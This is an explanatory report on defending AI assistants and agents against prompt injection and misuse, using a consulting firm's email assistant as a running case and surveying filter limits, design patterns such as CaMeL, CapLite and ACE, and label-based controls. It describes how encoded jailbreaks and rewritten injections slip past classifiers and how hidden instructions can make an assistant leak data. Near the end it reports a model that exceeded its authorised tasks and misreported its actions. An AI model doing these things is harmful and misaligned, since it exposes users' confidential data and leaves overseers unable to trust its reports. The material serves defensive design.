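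Adding up the leakage of separate replies is safe only if the replies are deterministic, or independent of one another once the attacker's forbidden question is settled. Otherwise, replies can reveal more together than they do separately. For example, an attacker learns nothing about a secret code from a random number alone, or from the sum of that number and the code alone, but can work out the code from both. The paper's theorem adds a term for this dependence, and when that term is large, the total can exceed ten times ε.

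The cap also limits only the average. At t = 0.2, one attacker in five still gets the real answer to a given question, with its full 0.5 bits. This may be tolerable when an attacker needs many answers, but the cap is a poor defence when a single answer could expose a severe vulnerability.

The main practical obstacle is that nobody knows I_max. No test can establish it, because it covers every possible question and attackers with different prior knowledge, while a test finds only the worst leakage among the questions tried. If the deployer measures 0.5 but the true value is 1, a setting of t = 0.2 leaks up to 0.2 per reply, twice the intended cap. Applying the mechanism only to sensitive questions would spare most users, but the experiment with harmless-looking questions shows how hard it is to identify the sensitive ones.

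### Legitimate users who want the same knowledge

Returning blank replies at random is a crude method, and a cleverer one might withhold only what attackers can use. Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every mechanism that keeps expected leakage below ε. It concerns legitimate users who come to the model to learn something:

U ≤ ε + H + A

U is the information a legitimate user gains from a reply. H is the uncertainty the user would still have about their own question if they knew the answer to the attacker's question. A is what the attacker learns from the reply about harmless answers. The bound has to hold for every malicious question, so the question with the smallest H + A sets the limit.

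Suppose a hospital doctor needs to know which dose of a drug is fatal, and a poisoner wants to know the same thing. H is then zero, and if the reply also teaches the poisoner nothing harmless, the doctor can gain at most ε. With ε at 0.1, the doctor can gain at most a tenth of a bit, while settling an evenly balanced yes-or-no question takes a full bit. Now suppose a pharmacist asks whether two drugs interact. If knowing the fatal dose doesn't help answer that question, H is a full bit and the bound allows a complete answer.

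The result explains why some false blocks persist however good the classifier is. They affect people whose work requires some of the information attackers want, and a deployer can help these people only by accepting more leakage or by treating them differently from anonymous users. The bound is only an upper limit on utility, so a bad filter can still give the pharmacist nothing. It measures utility in bits of information, which suits a search or a factual question better than a request to make a letter more polite.

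### Hiding everything except the task

Another approach is to limit what an outside service receives, so that it can do one task and learn nothing else. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to data. A phone might convert a photo of a face into a list of numbers, called a representation, and send only those numbers to a company that detects smiles. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a representation can be useful for its task without revealing anything beyond the task's answer.

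If every answer to a task has at least a small probability for every input, a representation that helps predict the right answer provably also helps an adversary infer some other attribute. This assumption is realistic for subjective judgements such as whether someone is smiling. Suppose that guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time and the representation raises this to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then for some other attribute, an adversary with the representation is at least 1.6 times as accurate as one who has only the task's answer.

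The researchers also tested this on about 13,000 photos of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the secret. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked more than the representation gained on the task. For instance, features learned for detecting smiles helped an adversary infer whether a person was white. When they trained the model to hide the attribute that leaked most, another one leaked instead.

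The theorem is about representations of data, so it proves nothing about filters on a language model's replies. It applies directly if the consulting firm sends processed versions of its emails to an outside provider, and it gives the firm reason to doubt any claim that the processing removes everything except what the task needs. However, the attribute that leaks may be one that nobody minds revealing. Stadler and colleagues suggest that a narrower definition of what counts as sensitive might permit a better trade-off.

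The theorem has an exception that matters more for the firm. If the answer follows exactly from the data, the sender can compute it and send only the answer. Whether an employee is free at three on Tuesday follows exactly from the calendar, so the application can send a yes or a no. The exception doesn't cover summarising, because the contents of a good summary don't follow exactly from the emails. Even an answer sent alone reveals something about whatever correlates with it, and repeated questions about free time would reveal much about someone's working day.

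### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball and Gluch, 2025) bases its limits on cryptography. The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), puts more emphasis on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it guards.

The proofs rely on time-lock puzzles. A sender can lock a message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that adding more computers doesn't speed up. The proofs show that a harmful request locked this way can be hidden inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that has to decide much faster can't open it or distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

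This theorem about input filters assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied and that the filter must let most of them through. Under these assumptions, no fast external filter works for every possible model. The proof uses a model specially built to look for hidden puzzles and solve them, and it does not show that any model on the market behaves this way.

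Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters covers a stronger defence, in which the filter may check the prompt together with the answer and may run for longer than the model. It applies to filters that the theorem of Glukhov and colleagues leaves out, and it does not require the user and the model to share a secret code. However, it assumes that recognising the harm takes far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem in a more general framework, with harm as a yes-or-no judgement rather than a score.

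Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let between 66% and 88% through. The experiment shows that these two filters were poor at detecting encoded text. It does not test the theorems, because simple codes are much weaker than time-lock puzzles. Both filters are also small and no longer new.

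The researchers conclude that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". This goes further than their theorems, which are worst-case comparisons of an external filter's running time with that of the model or of whoever eventually judges the harm. The theorems apply only to filters without access to the model's internal workings, so they don't cover Anthropic's probe, which has that access and takes little compute.

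### Attackers with limited skill, time and queries

One objection is that all these theorems describe the worst case. Real attackers make mistakes, get bored and run out of attempts, so a filter that a perfect attacker could beat may still stop most of them. Glukhov and colleagues partly accept this, and say that requiring a guarantee for every possible case may be too conservative.

The objection is strongest when an attack needs a model to do something difficult. The all-or-nothing theorem assumes that the model can apply any re-encoding without error. In practice, the attacks that got past Anthropic's two filters also made Claude Opus 4's answers much less accurate. But this obstacle is likely to shrink, because developers work hard to make models follow complicated instructions more reliably, which makes them more useful to everyone. A model with a code interpreter may already be able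 to carry out re-encodings that it can't do reliably by itself.

Attackers' limited skill protects a system less than it may seem to. In the experiment with innocent-looking questions, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters generated the questions, so a person needs little expertise to carry out such an attack. A capable attacker can also publish a method for others to copy.

A limit on queries can be a real safeguard, and information theory helps to estimate how much it is worth. Suppose an attacker wants to identify a secret that is equally likely to be any of K possibilities, with a chance of error no higher than δ, and no reply adds more than I bits to what the attacker knows. A standard result called Fano's inequality, which Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply to language models, gives the minimum number of queries:

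N ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ K − 1) / I

With a million possible codes and a 1% chance of error, an attacker needs at least 38 queries if each reply leaks 0.5 bits, and at least 375 if each leaks 0.05. A limit of 20 queries a day would hold the attacker off for one day in the first case and more than two weeks in the second, provided the attacker can't open more accounts.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler formula, log₂(1/δ) / I, but it isn't a strict minimum for every target. If the secret is a yes or no and the model reveals it outright, the reply carries one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven for a 1% chance of error. A deployer who used it to set a query limit could allow too many queries.

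Their experiments are more useful than that formula. They attacked seven models in three ways and found that attackers who adapted to each reply needed roughly half as many queries when the leakage doubled. Attackers who could see only the answers needed about a thousand queries, those who also saw the probability of each token needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. A deployer can therefore make attackers need many more queries by hiding signals that no required function uses, such as token probabilities, which none of the consulting firm's four functions needs.

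The researchers estimated leakage with methods that can only underestimate it. A query limit based on such an estimate will look safer than it is, so the firm should set its limit well below the calculated minimum.

### What the firm can and cannot rely on

The consulting firm can use the assumptions to find where its email assistant is exposed. A coded message is harmful only if it reaches someone who can decode it and shouldn't have the contents. Summaries and search results go to an employee who is already allowed to read the whole mailbox, so a message hidden in them would reveal nothing new. But drafts and invitations go to outsiders, so an instruction hidden in an incoming email could make the assistant hide confidential information in a reply that looks ordinary.

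The firm relies on employees to check each draft before they send it. The all-or-nothing theorem also applies to a person who reads only the draft, because its proof doesn't require the filter to be software. An employee will notice a confidential contract pasted into a reply, and perhaps a clumsy code, but can't be certain that an ordinary sentence has no second meaning for its recipient. Review is still worthwhile because it stops mistakes and crude attacks, which probably account for most of the risk, but it does not satisfy a requirement that confidential information never leave the firm.

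The theorems also help the firm judge vendors' claims. A filter that blocked 99% of attacks by skilled testers over a stated number of hours may be worth buying. But no amount of testing could establish a vendor's guarantee that a filter will stop every output with a forbidden meaning while the model still writes free text for outsiders. If the firm needs certainty that a draft reveals nothing from a particular file, it has to withhold that file from the model during drafting.

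## Redesigning the system so that required functions need less freedom

If no draft needs a particular file, the consulting firm can withhold it from the model during drafting, which makes the assistant safer and keeps it just as useful. A stricter threshold would instead block more requests from the firm's employees. A redesign can improve protection without making a required function perform worse, because it removes freedom the function doesn't need.

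The assistant has to search, summarise, draft and schedule, and these functions need very different amounts of freedom. An invitation has a fixed form, while a reply to an unhappy client could contain almost anything.

### Approved templates

Glukhov and colleagues propose templates as a response to their own theorem, under which no output filter can guarantee to catch every forbidden meaning. A template is a fixed text with gaps. Formally, it is a sequence

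T = (t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

in which each tᵢ is either an ordinary token from Σ or a variable from a separate set V. A variable points to content that the application stores separately, such as a name or a date.

For an email assistant, Glukhov and colleagues list templates such as a request for a meeting with ATTENDEES on DATE at TIME, where capitals mark the variables. Suppose an employee types "book me in with Priya at three on Thursday". The model only has to choose the template that fits, and ordinary software can fill in the variables and pass the result to the calendar. They also list templates for incoming mail, including one reporting that SENDER requests a meeting on DATE about TOPIC. A hidden instruction in an email might make the model choose the wrong template or give the wrong date, but the model can't produce a new kind of output, such as an order to forward the whole mailbox.

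Because the list is finite, a person can check every template on it, including what each one makes the next tool do. If requests must also fit templates, and the model always answers the same request in the same way, the deployer could work out every answer in advance and replace the model with a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues concede that such a table would be far less useful than a model. Outputs that are harmless alone can also be harmful together, and combinations are much harder to check than single outputs, since forty templates allow 64,000 sequences of three.

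Variables weaken the guarantee. With 200 colleagues, 250 working days and 18 half-hour slots a day, an invitation for one attendee has 900,000 possible forms, enough to carry almost 20 bits of hidden information. A variable that can hold any text, such as TOPIC, can carry far more. If another model reads that text, it can receive a hidden instruction. Glukhov and colleagues therefore suggest restricting variables to permitted values and letting ordinary software handle them.

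The table applies templates like theirs to four requests that the firm's employees might make.

| Request | Nearest template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book an hour with Priya on Thursday at three | Meeting with ATTENDEES on DATE at TIME | Complete |
| Find Maria's emails about the audit | Emails about TOPIC from SENDER | Complete only if the search can recognise messages that never mention the audit |
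| What is the client unhappy about? | SENDER shares progress on a project | Reports that an update arrived, but omits the complaint |
| Tell the client we'll be late, without blaming their team | Draft an email to RECIPIENT about SUBJECT | Records the request, but cannot supply the letter |

Templates could replace free text in scheduling and in the commands sent to the search tool, but not in summaries or drafts, whose useful content nobody could have written in advance.

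Even for scheduling, the templates have to cover enough requests. The firm requires 97% of invitations to be correct. If templates cover 98.5% of scheduling requests and the assistant handles 98.5% of those correctly, it only just meets that requirement. Glukhov and colleagues suggest finding templates by sorting past requests into common types. The firm should measure coverage on later requests, since the templates will fit the requests they were drawn from.

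### Six patterns for separating instructions from data

Besides using templates to limit the form of an output, a deployer can limit which parts of the system read untrusted text and what those parts can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for this, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

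The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions but never receives their results, so nothing in those results can influence it. For example, a shop's chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password settings. The pattern suits services with a short list of common requests. It could handle the firm's simplest scheduling requests, but it can't summarise messages because the model isn't allowed to read them.

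Under the plan-then-execute pattern, the model can receive tool results, but only after it commits to a list of tool calls. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, though it can still alter the body of the email. The pattern suits tasks whose steps don't depend on what the model finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under this pattern, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes.

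In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document. That model has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model then combines the answers. If an agent collects invoices this way, a malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file. The pattern suits the firm's search function, which has to recognise relevant messages that don't name the project.

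The firm would still have to check that the search meets its minimum of returning every message needed in 97% of searches. If a search should find five messages and the models judge each one independently, each model must recognise a relevant message 99.4% of the time, because 0.994⁵ is about 97%. Isolation makes this harder, because a model that sees only "fine, go ahead" can't tell which project the message belongs to without the messages before it. The firm could give each model a whole thread, but then one malicious message could hide the rest of its thread from the search.

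The dual LLM pattern divides the work between two kinds of model. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Its answer goes into a named variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. This suits summaries and drafts, where a model has to read strangers' messages and write freely. However, the quarantined model can still follow an instruction hidden in the text and conceal confidential information in a draft. Ordinary software could remove invisible characters from the draft, but not information encoded in the choice of ordinary words.

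Some longer tasks need more than a fixed list of steps. To tell an employee's regular collaborators about a holiday, for example, the assistant must find out who they are and send a message to each. Under the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a short program that can include loops and conditional steps and that calls quarantined models to process text. As with a fixed plan, untrusted text may still affect what the messages contain.

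The context-minimisation pattern removes text from the model's input once the model no longer needs it, which can protect against hostile users. Suppose a customer asks for a car quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the application deletes the request, and the model writes its answer from the query's results alone. This suits public chatbots, but it loses detail. For example, a medical chatbot built this way would ignore anything the patient said that its summary of the symptoms left out. The consulting firm would gain little, because its employees have no reason to attack an assistant that can do only what they can do themselves.

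### What two redesigned agents lose

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten example systems. One uses a company's databases to answer questions such as which of two products has better sales prospects. It writes database queries, runs Python code on the results, and repeats both steps until it judges the answer good enough. An attacker who can edit a database record can plant an instruction in it for the model to read.

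In the safer design, the model writes the query and the analysis code but never reads the data. The agent can still draw charts and answer questions that take one query, but it can no longer judge whether the results answer the question. If a query finds no sales because a product has changed its name, the agent will not notice the problem or try another query. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend running the Python code in a sandbox, which in their view does not reduce utility, although the analysis could still reveal confidential data.

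Their coding agent loses more of its usefulness. It reads online documentation, installs software packages and submits code, so a malicious web page could persuade it to install a harmful package. Asking a programmer to approve every sensitive step would defeat the purpose of automating the work, and limiting the agent to trusted sources would make it considerably less useful. The safest of their designs uses a quarantined model to turn documentation into a strict list of the functions a package offers, for example by limiting names to 30 characters. This probably removes any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and worked examples.

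These losses of utility are reasoned estimates, and nobody measured them on a working system. But they show why the same design can suit one deployer and not another. Analysts who ask simple questions may never need the database agent's second attempt. If a programming team requires its agent to use unfamiliar packages correctly, the agent might fall below the minimum without the examples.

### CaMeL

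Debenedetti and colleagues built a version of the code-then-execute pattern, called CaMeL, in 2025. It separates control, meaning the choice of which actions to take, from untrusted data in four steps:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls a quarantined model when untrusted text needs processing.
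3. The interpreter records where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against security policies and blocks the call if it breaks one.

The last two steps go further than a fixed plan. A plan can ensure that the assistant sends exactly one email, but a hidden instruction might still influence the email's contents. A policy could require, for example, that anything from a confidential file go only to people with access to that file.

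CaMeL was evaluated mainly with large commercial models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested whether smaller models can write the programs CaMeL needs. It ran 15 open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks. Thirteen of the models have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, which combine with planted instructions to make 949 attacked ones. The table gives averages over the 15 models.

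| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.5% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped almost every attack but lost more than half of the tasks that the unprotected agents completed. (It seems to do better under attack only because the second column counts a task once for every attack paired with it, which gives some tasks more weight.) One cause was that the models often failed to write a working program, even with up to ten rounds of repairs. For 8 of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a program that could run, and for one model 68% did.

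Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT also have the agent's own model write something that software then enforces, such as a list of permitted tool calls. A mistake in that list can let an attack through, whereas a mistake in CaMeL's program usually makes the task fail. A mistake in the program is safer and easier to notice, but it directly lowers utility.

The loss may be much smaller with a more capable model. In the Gemma 4 family, the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew. But across all 15 models there was no significant link between capability and such failures, and the largest had only 35 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how CaMeL would perform with the best commercial models. They do show that a company running a small model on its own computers can't assume its agent will still be usable with CaMeL.

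CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own alternative, uses software rather than the model to determine what is permitted. Fixed rules sort tools into those that only read and those that change something, mostly by the verbs in their names and descriptions. The model lists the changes it plans to make before it reads any outside data. The software then allows a change only if the user's request states every detail that determines who or what the change affects, such as a recipient or an amount. If the request doesn't name a recipient, the agent has to ask the user.

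No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite used less than a fifth of CaMeL's tokens. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL on average, but CaMeL did better by 12 to 14 percentage points on two Gemma models that write programs reliably. CapLite's plans can't repeat steps or depend on what the agent finds, and they often left out a change that the task needed. Software also doesn't check the free text of a message, so an injected instruction can still influence what an email says, though not who receives it.

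The test counted every request for confirmation as a failure, which makes CapLite look slightly less useful than it would be with a person present. Xu and colleagues attribute 8% to 12% of failures to these requests. Even if a user had answered them all and those tasks had then succeeded, the completion rate would have been only about 34% to 37%. On these averages, a deployer who needed a 40% completion rate would choose IPIGuard under the constrained rule and accept that about 3% of attacks succeed. None of the five defences would qualify if the deployer needed 50%.

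### ACE and untrusted apps

CaMeL and CapLite both trust the tools they use. But a model usually chooses between apps by reading their descriptions, so if a company lets employees install apps from other developers, an attacker can write a description that manipulates the choice. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *ACE* on an earlier system, IsolateGPT. A user wanted to compare fares from two taxi apps. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app, and the user received only the malicious app's fare.

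ACE (Abstract-Concrete-Execute) prevents this by having a model plan from the user's request alone, without information about which apps are installed. This abstract plan calls imaginary apps, such as one that loads a document and one that summarises text. A second stage matches each imaginary app to installed ones, judging each possible match separately so that one app's description cannot count against another app. If several apps would work, ACE prioritises the combination that needs the fewest privileges. Software then checks where the data would go and rejects a plan that, for example, passes bank details to an email app cleared only for personal information. Finally, each app runs in isolation with only the permissions and data it needs.

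Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which one app's output tries to trigger a second, malicious app. None of the malicious apps ran. ACE's planning models, by design, never read what an app returns, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

ACE's utility depended heavily on which models it used. With GPT-4o writing the abstract plan and o3-mini matching the apps, ACE chose the right app in 82.1% of cases and ran it successfully in 91.7% of those, for an overall rate of 75.2%. With GPT-4o in both roles, the overall rate was only 47.2%. The evaluation gives no completion rate for an unprotected system, so it doesn't show how much ACE reduces utility. A deployer who needs an overall rate of at least 70% could still use the first pair of models but not the second, because that minimum doesn't depend on how well an unprotected system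 performs.

ACE also relies on people to label their data correctly. If an employee forgets to mark bank details as financial, the check won't catch the leak.

### Requests that leave the action open

A system can fix its plan in advance only if the request determines what to do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into three kinds. A fully specified request gives the action and its details, such as "pay Anna £40". A parameter-open request gives the action but leaves details to a document, such as "pay this invoice". An action-open request leaves the action to the document, such as "do what Anna's email asks". Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often against action-open requests.

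An action-open request tells the agent to take instructions from the data, so no one can separate the user's instructions from the data. A fixed plan would have to allow every action that Anna might ask for. The consulting firm can avoid the problem by excluding such requests, if its four functions don't need them. It might have the assistant list what an email asks for and let the employee choose. Ma and colleagues point out that people usually delegate details, so a design that accepted only fully specified requests would exclude much normal use.

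Their tests also give some reason to prefer redesign to detection. They built a tool that repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction, with no feedback except whether each version worked. PIGuard, a classifier that detects injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. Some defences that limit an agent's actions held up much better. Five defences had strong results against fixed attacks on that model, and Progent was the only one of them that the rewriting did not weaken. Yet Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, so deployers should test the design with the model they will use.

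### Sensitivity labels that spread

ACE's check for bank details is an example of information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Each piece of data has a label stating how confidential or trustworthy it is. Anything that uses the data takes on its label, and the system blocks flows that break a rule. If the firm's assistant uses a confidential contract to write a paragraph, the paragraph becomes confidential too, and the system won't send it to an outsider. This check depends only on the paragraph's label, so the theorems about judging meaning don't apply.

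Strict rules of this kind can make an assistant nearly useless. Glukhov and colleagues describe a version that ranks users, models, tools and files by trust. A model may read only material at its own level or higher, so a highly trusted assistant couldn't read a stranger's email. As an exception, a less trusted model can read the email and pass on a completed template, such as a meeting request with a date. The trusted part of the system can use the template, whatever the email said, because its form is approved.

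Without such exceptions, labels accumulate, which is called label creep. Suppose the firm's assistant takes ten steps to prepare for a client meeting and reads a confidential contract at the third. If it remembers everything it has read, steps three to ten all carry the confidential label, even a routine message asking the client about parking. If the assistant read the contract last, only that step would carry the label. A second agent could also handle the contract, and the first would stay free of the label as long as it never needed the second agent's answer.

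### How far the layout of agents can help

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, used a simulation to study how much label creep depends on the way agents are connected. They measured utility loss as

L = tool calls with a high-sensitivity label / all tool calls.

The ten-step example has a loss of 0.8 when the assistant reads the contract third and 0.1 when it reads it last. Some loss is unavoidable when a task needs sensitive data. The researchers therefore also calculated an excess loss, which is the loss in a given layout minus the loss in an ideal layout with only the direct links the task requires.

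In the main comparison, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls. With four randomly chosen calls marked as sensitive, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points (one extra labelled call per task) in a star, where every message passes through a central agent. It was about 4 points in a hierarchy, 3 in a ring, and zero in a mesh, where all agents can contact each other directly. The losses arise because an agent that passes on sensitive information keeps the information's label and can then spread that label to other agents.

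But a mesh has more links to monitor. Five agents need 10 links, and twenty need 190. The researchers found that spreading a task over more agents reduced the loss but added links. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the loss. The consulting firm could do this by having one agent open confidential files and keeping those files from the agent that arranges meetings.

The simulation used randomly generated networks of tool calls as tasks and ran no language model. Its measure counts every labelled call as a loss, but a real system would block only the calls that break a rule. For example, an employee who may read the contract can also read a summary that carries the contract's label, so that label causes no loss. The results are therefore better evidence of which layouts spread labels least than of how much utility a real assistant would lose.

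No layout prevented the loss entirely, because even in the ideal one, labels spread from sensitive calls to later calls that depended on them. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label when the information is safe to release. The consulting firm could let software remove the label from an answer with a fixed form, such as whether an employee is free at three. A free-text reply based on a confidential contract has no fixed form, so someone authorized to release its contents would have to approve it.

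## What to do when no setting is both usable and safe enough

Even after a redesign, the consulting firm may find that no setting of its email assistant meets both the minimum utility bound and the required protection. It must then change what the assistant does, change who may use it, accept more risk or not run it. All of these have drawbacks, so the firm should first confirm that every setting has failed.

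### Ruling out the remaining settings

Suppose the firm requires an SCR of at least 0.90 and an AFR of at least 0.97. At a blocking threshold of 0.3, its filter has an SCR of 0.81 and an AFR of 0.95, so it misses both requirements. This result rules out every other threshold for the filter because, with the same attacks and legitimate sessions, loosening the threshold would not raise the AFR and tightening it would not raise the SCR.

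This shortcut works only when a stricter setting blocks everything that a looser one does. It doesn't work for DefensiveTokens, because twenty tokens protected one model less well than five did.

A setting that narrowly fails a test may qualify. If 93 of 100 testers fail to exploit the assistant, the measured AFR is 0.93 with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could be 0.97. If 930 of 1,000 testers fail, the margin shrinks to 1.6 points and the firm can reject the setting. More testing can't make a setting with a confirmed severe vulnerability acceptable.

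### Missing defences and real conflicts

A system can fail because nobody has built a good enough defence, or because a required function needs the same output that does the harm. More engineering can solve the first problem, but in the second case a stricter filter stops more attacks only by blocking more legitimate requests.

To find out which problem it has, the firm can collect legitimate requests that its filter blocked and similar attacks that got through. It then asks these questions about each pair:

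1. Does the attack depend on a file, tool or type of output that the function could do without? If so, the firm should remove it.
2. Could an expert with the same information as the filter tell the request from the attack? If so, the firm needs a better filter.
3. Could the expert tell them apart after learning who was asking? If so, the firm needs to verify its users.

If the answer to all three is no, the conflict is real, at least for that pair. For example, an attacker who has taken over a client's email account may ask for a report that the client might have requested. If the assistant's job is to send clients whatever reports they ask for, neither the message nor the sender's address distinguishes the two requests.

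A doctor and a poisoner who both ask what dose is fatal differ only on the third question. As long as the system treats them alike, Glukhov and colleagues' limit on information leakage applies to both, so a better filter would not help.

Sometimes no setting seems both usable and safe enough only because a defence is missing. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same Anthropic model, but Fable, the public version, has stricter filters on biology and cybersecurity requests than Mythos, which is limited to approved users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports tests of the model without these filters. With no system prompt, the model handled 94.67% of harmful requests harmlessly. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's public chatbot raised this to 99.53%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%. A deployer who had tested the model only without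 a system prompt might have greatly overestimated how much utility they would lose by making it safer.

The filters also improved. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and early testing found about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, around half of the earlier blocks added little or no protection.

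The firm can rarely prove that no better defence exists, so it should record what it tried and treat the conflict as real for now. It should also work out whether the danger comes from people who misuse the model or from the model's own conduct. Anthropic's filters restrict outputs to prevent misuse. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. Checking users' identities would not have helped, because the users had done nothing wrong.

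### Dropping or narrowing a function

The simplest response is to remove the function that causes the conflict. This needs no new technology, and nobody can exploit a function the system doesn't have. But a firm that runs the system without a required function has changed its requirements. It should say so and ask the affected employees what they will do instead.

Narrowing a function often loses less than removing it. The firm could let the assistant send reports automatically to colleagues but not to clients. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters similarly let Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in source code, the text programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches users. Defenders normally have the source code, but attackers often don't. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine compiled programs, and they lose the function.

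A deployer can also offer a powerful model through a product that does only one job. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos, and any customer on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the programme that gives direct access to the model. These customers get help with repairs but can't use the model for other cybersecurity work.

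### Partial answers

A model can also answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the rest. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this with a method it calls safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier model, o3, handled two requests for the same electrical details of igniting a firework compound. o3 fully answered the request that sounded technical and refused the blunter one. It had been trained to judge what the user seemed to intend, so changing the wording was enough to get the information.

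Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. It then writes many answers and receives a reward for each:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0, general guidance has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give general guidance.

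This reward doesn't treat safety as a fixed limit. An answer that breaks the policy slightly, with h = 1 and s = 0.7, would get a reward of 0.7, more than the general guidance gets. A developer who has declared a harm unacceptable therefore has to give any answer that contributes to it a safety score at or near zero.

Yuan and colleagues compared two test models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Reviewers read pairs of answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model wrote each answer.

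| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers were also less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, a grading model rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. But in the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. The researchers think these extra failures were probably minor.

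The gains in helpfulness don't show that specialists got what they needed. On the four-point scale used for automatic grading, an answer could score 3 by offering useful alternatives. When asked for the firing details, GPT-5 advised the user to check the manufacturer's data sheet and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. That might be enough for a public chatbot, but it would fall below the minimum for a fireworks company that required the calculation. Partial help also gives attackers pieces they may be able to combine. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious method, which keeps the existing boundary between answering and refusing but adds explanations and constructive suggestions to the refusals.

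For the consulting firm, a partial answer might be a draft that leaves a confidential price blank. The employee fills in the price in a few seconds, and the model never needs to read it.

### Wider access for verified users

When a request is harmless from one person and dangerous from another, a deployer can ask for proof of who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a system that refuses such requests by default and lets users unlock particular subjects. It has four parts:

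1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. The provider chooses a check that users must pass for each category.
3. A classifier decides which category the model's answer belongs to.
4. If the user hasn't passed the check, the system refuses and names the check required. When the classifier is unsure, the system may instead record the exchange and review the answer before the user sees it.

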